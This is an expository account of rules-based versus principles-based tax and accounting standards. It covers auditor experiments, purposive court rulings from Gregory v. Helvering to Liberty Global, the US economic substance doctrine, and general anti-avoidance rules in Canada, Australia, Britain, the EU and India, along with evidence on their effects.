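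### Experiments with preparers and auditors

In an experiment reported in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2011), Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis asked experienced preparers of financial statements to classify a lease. They varied the precision of the standard and the strength of the company's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees its accounts. Preparers who had the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment. A plausible reason is that a preparer at 89.8 percent can point to the numerical test, while one relying on "substantially all" has to defend a judgment.

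The benefit of broad standards seems to depend on the auditor. Karim Jamal and Hun-Tong Tan (2010) ran an experiment with financial managers, varying both the type of standard and the auditor's outlook. They concluded that principles-based standards would improve reporting only if auditors also became more oriented to principles.

An earlier experiment with tax practitioners suggests the opposite. Andrew Cuccia, Karl Hackenbrack and Mark Nelson (1995) found that practitioners used the latitude in a vague professional standard to justify the aggressive position a client wanted. Under a stricter standard, they instead read the evidence as more favourable to that position and were about as aggressive.

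These experiments mostly leave out the chance to redesign the transaction, which was the main way companies beat the 90 percent test. Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley (2002) came closer to practice by asking 253 auditors at one large firm to describe clients' attempts to manage their earnings, and the auditors recalled 515. Managers tended to structure transactions around precise standards and to stretch their judgments under imprecise ones. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when a client had structured a transaction to fit a precise standard. Clients may therefore still want to report aggressively under a vague standard, but they lose their best answer to an auditor's objection, which is that the transaction fits the rule. The survey relied on memory, and auditors could report only the attempts they had noticed.

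### Certainty, discretion and access to advice

Critics of broad standards say that people should be able to work out their tax before they owe it. Pagone (2009) argues in *Tax Uncertainty* that because tax is a compulsory taking of something a person has earned or owned, its incidence should be clear and predictable. The accountants' body ACCA warns in its principles of good taxation that principles-based regulation can reduce certainty. A common reply, made in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach Principles of the Rule of Law?*, is that even the most specific rules have borderline cases. Enforcement adds more uncertainty. Braithwaite and Braithwaite give the example of a speed limit of 60 that police apply only above about 65, unless the driver is rude or the officer wants to check something else.

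This reply shows that rules are less certain than they look, but not that standards are equally certain for everyone. A test of "actual control" creates no doubt for a company that owns all of its subsidiary, but it may for a company in an ordinary joint venture. Regulators sometimes welcome such doubt. David Tweedie, who chaired Britain's Accounting Standards Board, compared his principle-based regime to a cross-eyed javelin thrower who might not win but would keep the crowd alert. However, the doubt also affects honest businesses.

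Broad standards also shift power to tax authorities and courts. James notes in *Humpty dumpty's guide to tax law* that replacing rules with principles lets them interpret the law by its purpose. Officials may abuse this kind of power, but they may also hesitate to use it, as McBarnet found with Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel. From 1991, the panel could override literal compliance if a company's accounts did not give "a true and fair view", and it announced that it would. Ten years later, it had never used the power against creative compliance. Its chairman called its powers "draconian", and a defeat in court could have encouraged others to copy the winning scheme. This is one agency's record over one decade, and a bolder agency might abuse its power as critics fear.

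Both broad standards and precise rules favor taxpayers with good advisers. British accountants often asked tax officials informally about "hypothetical" transactions, and so learned how the authority would read a principle. Taxpayers without an adviser couldn't do this. Precise rules reward expensive advice too, since a company needs skilled lawyers to build an orphan subsidiary. Which approach is better probably depends on whom the law addresses. Millions of wage earners are better off with a number they can look up, while a bank with a tax department can cope with a principle.

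### Rules with an overriding principle

Many legal systems combine precise rules for ordinary cases with a broad standard that overrides them when literal compliance would defeat their purpose. British company law, for example, required directors to depart from a specific accounting rule if following it would not give a true and fair view. A statutory general anti-avoidance rule does much the same for tax.

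Some companies got around the accounting override by arguing that they could leave the misleading figures in the accounts, as the specific rules required, and give the true picture in the notes. Lenders and analysts calculate debt ratios from the figures, so the notes did little to correct the impression. The panel also weakened the override, because it tended to insist on the specific rules when companies invoked the override themselves.

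A principle can also turn back into rules. The Accounting Standards Board took nine years and four drafts to issue FRS 5, a standard requiring companies to report the substance of their transactions. Companies and accountants complained that it was too vague, and the board added detailed examples, which some readers then treated as new rules to work around. McBarnet sees the same danger in every ruling, court decision and failure to object, because advisers learn a little more from each one about where the principle stops applying. She concludes that changing the law will not be enough unless taxpayers and their advisers also change their attitude to it.

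John Braithwaite proposes making the principle binding and treating the detailed rules only as illustrations of it. Taxpayers could then no longer protect a scheme by fitting it to the wording of an illustration. If National Insurance had applied to pay in any form that employees could readily turn into cash, with shares as one example, the switch to fine wine would have failed. Picciotto's *Constructing Compliance* (2007) supports combining purposive principles with detailed rules, but stresses that regulators and taxpayers shape what compliance means through their dealings with each other. On that view, nobody can fix the meaning of the principle or the rules entirely in advance.

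Australia tried to draft tax law in this way. According to the Australian Treasury's 2005 paper *The coherent principles approach to tax law design*, a principle should state the essence of all the outcomes intended in its field, in terms that readers can connect with the real world, and not just be a less specific rule. But Deutsch (2018), looking back on the idea after about 15 years in *The old chestnut*, found that drafters were still writing detailed rules and said little about the principles behind them. Australia's law on capital gains tax filled more than 400 pages, and its law on fringe benefits tax more than 250.

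## How courts read tax law by its purpose

Judges can try to work out the principle behind a rule even when its drafters say little about it. A judge who reads a tax statute purposively considers not only whether the taxpayer's arrangement fits its words, as a literal reader would, but also what kind of arrangement the legislature meant those words to cover. A purposive reading can defeat a scheme that nobody foresaw. It can also recover tax that people have already avoided, which few of the 1986 changes in Hines's study did.

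In 1935, the highest courts of the United States and Britain ruled on this question within about four months of each other and seemed to reach opposite answers. (Lawyers date the British case to 1936, the year of the volume that reports it.)

### Gregory v. Helvering

Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in a company called Monitor. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had handed them to her, she would have received a taxable dividend of about $133,000. But a 1928 statute let shareholders receive shares tax-free in a corporate "reorganisation". The definition of a reorganisation included a company transferring some of its assets to another company that the same shareholders controlled. Gregory used this definition in September 1928.

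1. On September 18, she set up a new company, Averill.
2. Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to Gregory. She treated this as a reorganisation and so reported no gain on receiving the Averill shares.
3. On September 24, Averill dissolved and distributed the Monitor shares to her.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.

Gregory reported a capital gain of about $76,000 because she could subtract part of what she had paid for her United shares. She therefore paid a lower rate on a smaller amount.

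Gregory's transactions matched the definition of a reorganisation word for word, and the first tribunal to hear the case accepted them, but the Supreme Court did not. Justice Sutherland agreed that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, so her motive alone did not defeat her claim. But he took a "plan of reorganization" to mean a plan to reorganise a business, and Averill never had any business. It existed for six days to transfer shares from United to Gregory. He called the steps "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

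### The Duke of Westminster

The Duke of Westminster paid his gardener, Frank Allman, £3 a week. For surtax, an extra tax on high incomes, the duke could not deduct wages but could deduct annual payments he was legally bound to make. He therefore signed a deed promising Allman £1 18s a week for seven years, if both men lived that long, and paid him the remaining £1 2s as wages. The duke's solicitors wrote to Allman that he could still claim full wages for future work on top of the deed payments, but that they expected him to accept his usual total of £3.

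The tax authority argued that the payments under the deed were wages in substance. Four of the five judges in the House of Lords disagreed. The duke owed the money whether or not Allman kept working for him, and the majority held that the letter did not oblige Allman to give up any wages. Lord Tomlin said that a man is "entitled if he can to order his affairs" so as to pay less tax. Lord Atkin dissented because he thought that Allman had accepted the arrangement in the letter and that this made the payments part of his pay.

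The House of Lords accepted the form of the arrangement because the deed had changed the two men's legal rights. Allman could have resigned and still collected £1 18s a week. But Gregory's steps had legal effects too, since Averill was a validly formed company and owned the shares. The House of Lords applied the statute to the legal rights that the deed created, while the Supreme Court applied it to what the whole sequence of steps had achieved.

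### From Ramsay to UBS

After the Westminster decision, British advisers could build schemes out of steps that were each legally genuine. In *Ramsay* (1981), a farming company with a taxable gain bought a circular scheme. It acquired another company and made two loans to it, on terms that allowed one change in the interest rates. Raising the rate on one loan made that loan more valuable and the borrower's shares less valuable. The farming company sold the loan at a profit that it claimed was exempt from tax, and the shares at a loss of about £175,000, which it set against its gain.

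The House of Lords disallowed the loss. Lord Wilberforce accepted that courts must respect genuine documents, but said that *Westminster* did not require them to look at each document in isolation. When people intend a series of steps to operate together, a court can consider the series as a whole. The steps in this case, taken together, had produced neither a gain nor a loss.

*Furniss v Dawson* (1984) extended this approach beyond circular schemes. The Dawson family had arranged to sell their clothing companies to a buyer for £152,000. To postpone tax on their gain, they first exchanged their shares for shares in Greenjacket, a new Isle of Man company, which sold the clothing companies to the buyer the same day. The buyer ended up with the business and Greenjacket kept the money, but the House of Lords still taxed the family as if they had sold directly. Lord Brightman held that courts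 could ignore a step only if it belonged to a preordained series and had no commercial purpose apart from avoiding tax.

Those conditions looked like a general rule against steps taken only for tax reasons. In *Barclays Mercantile v Mawson* (2004), the House of Lords said that no such rule existed. A finance company had paid about £91 million for an Irish gas company's pipeline, leased it back, and claimed tax deductions for spending on equipment. Most of the price went into deposits that secured the rent, so the gas company could not freely spend it. The judges allowed the deductions because they depended under the statute on what the buyer had spent, and the buyer had bought a pipeline for its leasing trade. The judges said that courts should first decide what kind of transaction a provision covers, and then look realistically at whether the whole arrangement is of that kind. A lack of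 commercial purpose matters only if the provision, read in this way, requires one.

Advisers had meanwhile responded to *Furniss* by adding a small risk that a scheme would not go to plan, so that nobody could call it preordained. On the same day as *Mawson*, the House of Lords decided in *Scottish Provident* that a court could disregard such a risk if the parties had gone ahead assuming it would not materialise.

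*UBS* (2016) involved a similar device. Parliament had exempted employees from income tax when they received shares they might have to forfeit, and taxed them later instead. UBS paid bonuses in shares of a specially created offshore company. Employees would forfeit the shares if London's main share index rose sharply within a few weeks, which was unlikely. Otherwise, they could soon turn the shares into cash. The Supreme Court, which had replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, held that the exemption covered only restrictions with a business or commercial purpose, although the provision did not mention one. But the court refused to treat the bonuses as cash, so the employees owed tax on the value of the shares they received.

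UBS set up its scheme in early 2004, and the case ended in March 2016. In Konrad's terms, the lag was about twelve years, although the tax authority could still collect the tax afterwards. Parliament enacted a GAAR in 2013, too late to cover these bonuses.

### The economic substance doctrine

American judges developed *Gregory* into a doctrine. *Patel v. Commissioner* (Jones, 2025), a unanimous US Tax Court opinion, describes two tests that courts typically applied to a suspect transaction. The objective test was whether the transaction had economic effects beyond saving tax, and the subjective test was whether the taxpayer had a non-tax purpose. Some federal appeals courts required a transaction to pass both tests, others accepted either one, and others weighed the two as factors.

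Congress settled that disagreement in 2010 by writing the economic substance doctrine into the Internal Revenue Code as section 7701(o). A transaction to which the doctrine is relevant must now pass both tests. It must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than reducing that tax. For individuals, the section applies only to transactions connected with a business or investment.

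Suppose a company borrows $10 million at 5 percent and invests it for a year at 5.5 percent. The deal's legal form produces a $5 million tax loss, even though the company has not lost any money.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Interest earned | $550,000 |
| Interest paid | −$500,000 |
| Fees | −$40,000 |
| Profit before tax | $10,000 |
| Tax saved by the $5 million loss, at 21 percent | $1,050,000 |

Before 2010, the company might have argued in some courts that a $10,000 profit was enough, though judges in the ACM litigation, over a corporate shelter set up in 1989, had already refused to accept a nominal profit. Under section 7701(o), courts now give weight to an expected profit only if its present value is substantial compared with that of the expected tax benefit, and they count fees as a cost. According to the tax litigation blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026), Congress added this comparison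 to stop taxpayers from relying on remote chances of profit. The company's profit is about 1 percent of the tax saved, so it would hardly count. The company would also fail the purpose test unless it had another reason for the deal.

Congress did not say what percentage is substantial. If the threshold were 10 percent, the company could reach it by borrowing $29 million on the same terms, which would raise the profit to $105,000. A fixed percentage would repeat the problem with the 90 percent test for leases. Without a set threshold, an adviser can't promise that the larger deal would work, and a court could treat the extra borrowing as more evidence that the company only wanted the tax loss.

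A taxpayer who fails the tests owes the tax plus a penalty of 20 percent, or 40 percent if the return did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. In the example, the penalty is $210,000 or $420,000. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) notes that disclosure after filing comes too late to avoid the higher rate. The penalty is strict, so a taxpayer can't escape it by showing that a lawyer approved the deal.

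Professional advice can still protect a taxpayer from other penalties. In *Otay Project v. Commissioner*, decided in February 2026, the Tax Court refused deductions of more than $713 million, partly because the restructuring behind them lacked economic substance. But it imposed no penalties, because the taxpayers had relied in good faith on opinions from three firms, as Holland & Knight's *No $713 Million Deduction in Partnership Basis-Shifting Transaction* (2026) explains.

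### When the doctrine is relevant

Section 7701(o) applies only to a transaction to which the economic substance doctrine "is relevant", and it requires courts to decide relevance as if Congress had never enacted the section. Courts before 2010 had not treated relevance as a separate step, so judges have had to infer a test from cases that didn't contain one.

The Patel case concerned a Texas eye surgeon who set up two small insurance companies. His businesses paid them just over $4.5 million in premiums over four years and deducted the payments. The law let a small insurer exclude premiums from its taxable income up to an annual limit, which was $1.2 million for most of the period. The surgeon's assistant once emailed to ask "what the max is that we can pay into the captive". The businesses also kept their commercial insurance, which cost at most $106,000 a year.

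The Tax Court had already ruled in 2024 that these payments were not insurance premiums, which was enough to deny the deductions. The doctrine mattered in 2025 because it carried a stricter penalty. Jones held that courts must decide relevance separately from the two tests, since the word would otherwise add nothing, and that they should look at where earlier courts had applied the doctrine. Earlier courts had applied it to insurance companies owned by their customers, so it was relevant here. The Patels owed the penalty for three years, at the 40 percent rate for two of them.

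The Tax Court has since applied *Patel* to another small insurer in *Royalty Management*, which Federal Tax Procedure (2026) discusses. In *Kadau*, also decided in 2026, the owners of a small insurer conceded that the economic substance doctrine was relevant.

The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) is a harder case because the company admitted that it failed both tests. The company was the American subsidiary of a British telecommunications group and indirectly held a majority stake in Telenet, a Belgian company. It planned to sell the stake to its British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion.

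A 2017 US tax reform let American companies deduct certain dividends from foreign subsidiaries. In return, it taxed much of those subsidiaries' profit every year, whether or not they paid it out. Only an American shareholder that held the subsidiary on the last day of the subsidiary's tax year owed the annual tax. When a company sold a foreign subsidiary, the law treated the gain as a dividend, up to the subsidiary's qualifying earnings. The company could therefore deduct the whole gain if the subsidiary had large enough earnings that had escaped the annual tax.

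Liberty Global created such earnings in four days in December 2018, in a plan called Project Soy. The main step changed the legal form of Telenet's operating company. American tax law had treated the company as a branch of the Telenet holding company. After the change, the law treated it as a separate corporation that had bought the branch's business, partly with debt and preferred shares. This gave the holding company a gain of more than $4.5 billion on paper, although no business had left the group. Liberty Global's subsidiary then sold its stake on December 28, three days before the year ended.

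The US Treasury tried to close the gap in 2019 with a temporary regulation that applied retroactively from the start of 2018. Liberty Global first complied, then claimed a refund of nearly $110 million and sued. A district court struck down the regulation because the Treasury had issued it without first notifying the public and letting it comment. The government then relied on the economic substance doctrine instead.

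On April 21, 2026, the Tenth Circuit ruled against Liberty Global by two votes to one. Judge Murphy held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the Code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. The company had not argued that Congress intended the benefit it claimed.

Judge Eid dissented, arguing that the doctrine is relevant only if the provision that grants the benefit uses a term that depends on economic reality or motive, such as "loss", "indebtedness" or the "reorganization" in *Gregory*. She also argued that Project Soy's earnings could not be artificial on December 28 if the government would have taxed them as real on December 31. This is a strong objection to calling the earnings artificial, but a weaker one to the majority's reasoning about purpose, because Congress could have meant to tax those earnings once without meaning them to support a deduction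 after escaping the tax. Eid replied that courts should not correct Congress's drafting errors.

Under her approach, as in *Mawson*, whether commercial purpose matters depends on the particular provision. But she would consider it only if a term in the provision introduced it, whereas the British judges in *UBS* required a commercial purpose under an exemption that didn't mention one.

On August 17, 2026, the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case. The order, *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026), shows that three judges would have reheard it. Eid wrote for them that her approach was in line with Patel. Liberty Global's only remaining appeal is to the US Supreme Court, which chooses the cases it hears. The law firm Davis Polk sees a tension between the April ruling and the Tax Court's decision. An industry group quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* objects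 that companies relying in good faith on the Code's wording could face strict penalties without fair notice of the standard.

### Choosing between two routes

Courts would reach the wrong result if they applied the tests to every transaction. Suppose a foreign parent wants to put $10 million into its wholly owned American subsidiary. It can buy more shares or lend the money at 6 percent. With a loan, the subsidiary deducts $600,000 of interest a year and saves $126,000 at a 21 percent tax rate, leaving aside limits on interest deductions. It could not deduct dividends. The parent owns all of the subsidiary either way, so choosing the loan hardly changes the parent's economic position, and tax may be its only reason for the choice.

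The choice between debt and shares could fail both tests, even though the statute allows either. The committee report on section 7701(o) gave this choice as an example of a basic business decision to which the doctrine should not apply. In a 2001 case about the delivery company UPS, an appeals court had said that requiring a non-tax reason for the choice would prohibit tax planning. The Tenth Circuit majority and Judge Eid would probably both allow the loan, the majority because Congress intended companies to have the choice and Eid because nothing in the Code makes that choice depend on motive. A court could still ask whether the money was really a loan, for instance if nobody expected the subsidiary to repay it.

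A taxpayer may also choose when to sell. In *Cottage Savings* (1991), a savings institution exchanged mortgages that had fallen in value for others worth almost the same, so that it could deduct the loss. The loss was real, unlike the straddle traders' losses, and the Supreme Court allowed the deduction even though the exchange barely changed the institution's economic position.

Project Soy consisted largely of choices such as a company's legal form, its mix of debt and shares, and the date of a sale. Eid examined them one at a time and found each permissible. The majority considered the series as a whole, as Lord Wilberforce had in *Ramsay*, because advisers could otherwise protect any scheme by including ordinary transactions in it. The majority did not decide whether such a choice is exempt when a taxpayer makes it outside such a series.

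## General anti-avoidance rules

Some schemes work even when courts read the statute in light of its purpose. The farming company in *Ramsay* lost its case because its scheme, viewed as a whole, had produced no loss. Another taxpayer may have exactly the loss the statute describes but use it in a way that defeats the reason for allowing losses. A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) is a statutory standard that lets an authority cancel the tax benefit in such a case, even if the taxpayer has complied with the specific rules.

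Canada enacted its general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) in 1988 to interrupt a cycle in which Parliament closed tax loopholes and taxpayers found new ones. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), Parliament's fixes had made the tax law increasingly convoluted and had themselves opened new loopholes. Corporate tax revenue in 1985–86 fell $1.2 billion short of forecasts, apparently largely because companies had made unexpected use of losses from earlier years. According to a 1987 government white paper, specific rules also did nothing about transactions completed before the rules took effect. Parliament removed some specific rules that it expected the GAAR to replace.

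### The parts of a GAAR

The first part of a general anti-avoidance rule is the arrangement the tax authority wants to challenge. Statutes define it broadly so that a taxpayer can't defend a scheme one step at a time, the way Judge Eid defended Project Soy. In Canada, a single step taken for tax reasons can bring a whole series of transactions under the rule.

The tax benefit is the difference between the tax due under the arrangement and the tax due on what the taxpayer would otherwise have done. Suppose a company sells a building through a chain of subsidiaries and pays no tax, when it would have owed $300,000 on a direct sale. The benefit is $300,000 if the company would otherwise have sold the building directly, but zero if it would have kept the building. The company may therefore argue that it would have kept the building rather than pay the tax. An Australian court accepted an argument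 of this kind in the *RCI* case of 2011. Two years later, the Australian Parliament closed this loophole in the GAAR by telling courts to ignore tax costs when they work out what the taxpayer would have done.

The purpose test in a general anti-avoidance rule excludes transactions that people carried out for reasons other than saving tax, and the abuse test excludes those that used a tax relief as intended. If a worker pays into a pension to save tax, the purpose test doesn't exclude the payment, but the abuse test does because the worker used the relief as intended.

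If the GAAR applies, the authority has to decide what tax to charge instead. Under Canada's *Income Tax Act*, officials can disallow a deduction, allocate income to someone else or recharacterise a payment, as far as is reasonable to deny the tax benefit. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence on purpose or abuse is evenly balanced.

### How the designs differ

| | Purpose test | Abuse test | Remedy | Burden of proof on abuse |
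|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, section 245 | One of the main purposes (until 2024, the primary purpose) | Misuse or abuse of the provisions | Reasonable adjustments to deny the benefit | Government |
| Australia, Part IVA | Sole or dominant purpose | None separate from purpose | Tax commissioner may cancel the benefit | No separate test; taxpayer must disprove the assessment |
| UK, Finance Act 2013 | Main purpose or one of them | "Double reasonableness" | Just and reasonable adjustments | Tax authority |
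| EU, 2016 directive | Main purpose or one of them | Defeats the law's purpose and is not genuine | Authority ignores the arrangement | Largely left to national law |
| Tax treaties, principal purpose test | One of the principal purposes | Exception if the benefit fits the treaty's purpose | Authority refuses the treaty benefit | Taxpayer |

Australia's Part IVA, which dates from 1981, relies almost entirely on a scheme's purpose. A court considers eight matters, including the scheme's form and substance, its timing and how it changed people's finances, and decides what purpose a reasonable observer would infer. The taxpayer's actual intention doesn't matter. Tax savings from choices that the statute expressly offers don't count as tax benefits unless someone set up a scheme to qualify for those choices.

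The British rule is narrower. An arrangement is abusive only if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions. The taxpayer therefore keeps the benefit if a sensible person could consider the arrangement reasonable, even if the court does not. The tax authority must consult an independent advisory panel before it uses the rule. The panel's opinion is not binding, but a court must take it into account. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel rejected a scheme for rewarding staff in gold bullion, which was similar to the fine wine bonuses that had avoided National Insurance years before.

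The EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive of 2016 required member states to have a general anti-avoidance rule for corporate tax from 2019. The rule applies to an arrangement if one of its main purposes is to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law, and the arrangement is "not genuine", meaning that it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. Member states may adopt stricter rules.

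Many tax treaties now contain a similar standard called the principal purpose test. Suppose a lender in a country without a treaty routes a loan through a company in a treaty country, which cuts the tax rate on $1 million of interest from 20 to 5 percent. If it is reasonable to conclude that the lower rate was a principal purpose of the route, the borrower's country can charge the full $200,000 instead of $50,000. The taxpayer can keep the lower rate by showing that it fits the treaty's purpose, whereas under Canada's section 245 the government has to prove abuse.

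### Selling a company's losses

Canadian companies can carry a business loss forward for up to 20 years and deduct it from later profits. To stop people buying failed companies for their losses, section 111(5) of the Income Tax Act cancels old losses when someone acquires control of a company, unless the company carries on the same or a similar business. "Control" here means legal control, which normally means having enough votes to elect a majority of the directors.

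Forbes Medi-Tech, a struggling drug research company, had about $90 million in unused losses, research expenses and tax credits. By November 2007, it had six months of cash left and little prospect of using these tax benefits. It made a deal with a venture capital company, Matco.

1. In 2008, Forbes's shareholders exchanged their shares for shares in a new parent company, Newco. Forbes then moved its assets and debts to Newco, which left it with little besides its tax deductions.
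2. Matco paid about $3 million for a debenture, a loan that it could convert into 35 percent of Forbes's voting shares and all its non-voting shares. Together, these made up 79 percent of the equity. Matco also guaranteed Newco at least $800,000 for the rest, which carried 65 percent of the votes.
3. Newco and Forbes agreed that, without Matco's consent, Forbes would not issue shares, pay dividends, sign contracts or do anything except consider a business opportunity that Matco would bring.
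4. In December 2008, Matco brought in a fund manager that wanted to buy corporate debt cheaply after the financial crisis. The fund manager used Forbes for this instead of setting up a new company, and renamed it Deans Knight.
5. In March 2009, Deans Knight raised just over $100 million from new investors. It later deducted nearly $65 million of the old losses and other items from its investment income.

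Newco received about $3.8 million, or roughly 4 cents for each dollar of deductions. Matco never held a majority of the votes. Its managing director bought 100 Forbes shares through a separate company that did not sign the agreement, because a contract signed by every shareholder could have given Matco legal control.

In the Supreme Court, everyone accepted that the deal complied with section 111(5). The company also no longer disputed that the series of transactions had produced a tax benefit or that its primary purpose was to turn the deductions into money. The court only had to decide whether the transactions were abusive. The trial judge had found no abuse because, in his view, Forbes had remained free to refuse Matco's proposal. An appeal court disagreed, and in May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the company by seven votes to one.

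Justice Rowe, for the majority, distinguished the reason for a provision from the means Parliament chose to carry it out. He called the legal control test a "rough proxy". Parliament wanted to stop unrelated parties from acquiring a company to set its losses against the income of a different business for new shareholders. Deans Knight had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and only its tax deductions connected it to the old drug company. It was not really free to refuse, because it could do no other business and Newco would have lost the guaranteed payment.

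The history of section 111(5) supported this reading. The original 1958 test applied when people who had owned no shares at the end of the previous year acquired more than half the shares. Within two years, an adviser pointed out that a buyer could escape it by buying a single share before the year ended. Parliament switched to a control test in 1963, and later extended it to people who held a contractual right to acquire control. In 2013 it added section 256.1, which applies to some buyers who acquire more than 75 percent of a company's value without acquiring control (EY, *Supreme Court of Canada applies GAAR in Deans Knight*, 2023). The Supreme Court applied the GAAR to a deal that predated this patch, but its ruling came 15 years after the deal. By then, the company had about $21.6 million on deposit with the tax authority, which it forfeited (Deans Knight Income Corporation, 2023).

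Justice Côté, dissenting, argued that when Parliament leaves a highly foreseeable gap open, the gap is probably intentional, and a court that closes it overrides the legislature. The Income Tax Act has had a broader test, control in fact, since 1988, and Parliament applied it to many provisions but not to this one. Rowe replied that control in fact would have caught innocent cases, such as a lender that gained influence over a struggling company through a rescue loan but never used that influence. Parliament could therefore have rejected the broader test without meaning to permit trade in losses. This explains the drafting convincingly, but it leaves unclear how much contractual influence is too much. Rowe refused to state a replacement test, reasoning that the GAAR compares a result with a rationale and does not add a new threshold.

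The company might have had a better chance in Britain. An experienced tax judge and a Supreme Court judge saw no abuse in the deal, and under Britain's double reasonableness test their view would have helped the company, though it would not have settled the matter.

### Canada's 2024 amendments

Krishna, in *GAAR and The Westminster Principle*, attributes the amendments of June 2024 to the government's frustration at losing a fair share of its GAAR cases. The amendments lowered the threshold for purpose. Previously, a company that reorganised mainly to simplify its management, but also to use up a subsidiary's losses, could have escaped the GAAR because tax was not its main purpose. Now the GAAR can apply if the tax benefit was one of the main purposes, so more cases will depend on whether the transaction was abusive.

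Parliament also made a significant lack of economic substance an important sign of abuse. Factors that suggest such a lack include a circular flow of money, an expected tax benefit larger than the expected non-tax return, and a purpose that is almost entirely about tax. Unlike the American tests in section 7701(o), these are factors to weigh, and a transaction that lacks substance is not automatically abusive. These factors might have added little in *Deans Knight*, where investors had put $100 million at real risk.

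The amendments introduced a penalty of 25 percent of the tax at stake as well. Before that, a taxpayer who lost under the GAAR generally owed only the tax and interest. Let *q* be the probability that the authority finds a scheme and defeats it, and *T* the tax that the scheme would save. Ignoring fees and interest, the expected gain without a penalty is (1 − *q*)*T*, which is positive unless defeat is certain. With a 25 percent penalty, it is

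(1 − *q*)*T* − 0.25*qT* = (1 − 1.25*q*)*T*,

which is negative once *q* exceeds 80 percent. Under Britain's GAAR penalty of 60 percent, the break-even point is 62.5 percent. These figures are high, so a GAAR with a modest penalty will not deter a taxpayer who cares only about the expected gain and thinks the chance of defeat is even.

Canadian taxpayers can avoid the penalty by disclosing the transaction, or by showing that they reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about an almost identical one. Disclosure reduces what a taxpayer can lose but also raises *q*. According to EY (2024), the amendments also gave the tax authority more time to reassess GAAR cases. Most of the amendments apply to transactions from January 1, 2024, and the penalty applies to those from June 20, 2024.

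### Tiger Global and the 2017 cut-off

A new GAAR raises the question of whether it applies to arrangements people made before it existed. India's took effect on April 1, 2017. In 2018, the American investment firm Tiger Global sold its stake in the online retailer Flipkart to Walmart for 145 billion rupees, about $1.6 billion at 2026 exchange rates. It had bought the shares through companies in Mauritius before the GAAR took effect. Under a 1982 treaty, only Mauritius could tax such companies' gains on shares, and it did not. A 2016 amendment let India tax these gains, but not on shares bought before April 2017. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *What did the Supreme Court hold on Tiger Global* (2026), the Indian tax authority nevertheless withheld about 9.7 billion rupees.

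India's GAAR regulations contained two provisions that were hard to reconcile. As Mondaq's *Tiger Global and Beyond* sets out, one exempted income from the transfer of investments made before April 2017. The other applied the GAAR to any arrangement that produced a tax benefit after that date, regardless of when it was made. The Delhi High Court ruled for Tiger Global, but India's Supreme Court reversed the decision on January 15, 2026. It treated Tiger Global's Mauritian companies as part of an arrangement, which had produced a tax benefit in 2018. According to DLA Piper (2026), the ruling applies the GAAR to old investments if they are sold after the cut-off.

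This reading leaves little for the exemption to cover, because foreign investors hold most large investments through some kind of arrangement. Bloomberg Government's *India’s Top Court Ruling Expands Reach of Anti-Avoidance Rules* (2026) reported concern that the authority would now examine other investors' past deals. *India’s GAAR grandfathering of legacy investments* (Vasudevan, Vasudevan and Hotwani, 2026) reported that by June India had amended its GAAR to protect investments made before April 2017, but that some questions remained open.

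The amendment may not restore the treaty exemption in full, because the Supreme Court also had other grounds for denying it. The court held that the exemption covered only direct sales, whereas Tiger Global's companies had sold shares in a Singapore company whose value came largely from India. It also held that a Mauritius certificate of residence did not prevent the authority from examining who really made the decisions. EY (2026) adds that judge-made anti-avoidance doctrine was a fallback if the GAAR did not apply. The treaty had no principal purpose test at the time of the sale, but in 2024 India and Mauritius signed a protocol to add one.

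### Evidence that GAARs reduce avoidance

*The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It compares companies across countries using a stacked difference-in-differences design, which treats each country's adoption or strengthening of a GAAR as a separate experiment, compares that country's companies with companies elsewhere over the same years, and pools the experiments. Suppose companies' average tax rate rises from 24 to 27 percent in a country that adopts a GAAR, and from 24 to 25.5 percent in the comparison countries. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or 1.5 percentage points.

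Cowx and Kerr found that avoidance fell by a statistically and economically significant amount after a country adopted or strengthened a GAAR. It fell for both domestic and multinational companies. The drop was largest both among companies that had avoided the most tax beforehand and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof.

The comparison removes worldwide trends, but not the effects of other reforms that a country made at the same time. Governments often pass a GAAR as part of a wider package against avoidance, so the estimated effect of the GAAR would include some of the effect of the rest. The result on burden of proof is also only suggestive, because countries that put the burden on taxpayers may differ in other ways. A higher tax payment also doesn't show whether a company gave up an abusive scheme or an acceptable one that it had become nervous about.

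The effect of China's GAAR is hard to measure because other tax reforms took effect at the same time. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, followed 517 Chinese companies from 2006 to 2010 and found less avoidance after the GAAR took effect on January 1, 2008. But the same law consolidated the corporate tax system and cut the main rate from 33 to 25 percent, which made avoidance less valuable. The financial crisis also began that year. Every company became subject to the GAAR on the same day, so a comparison within China can't isolate its effect. Leung and colleagues attribute the fall to the new legislation as a whole. They also found that having a large international auditor, or directors with tax expertise, restrained avoidance less after 2008, perhaps because the law was already preventing some of it.

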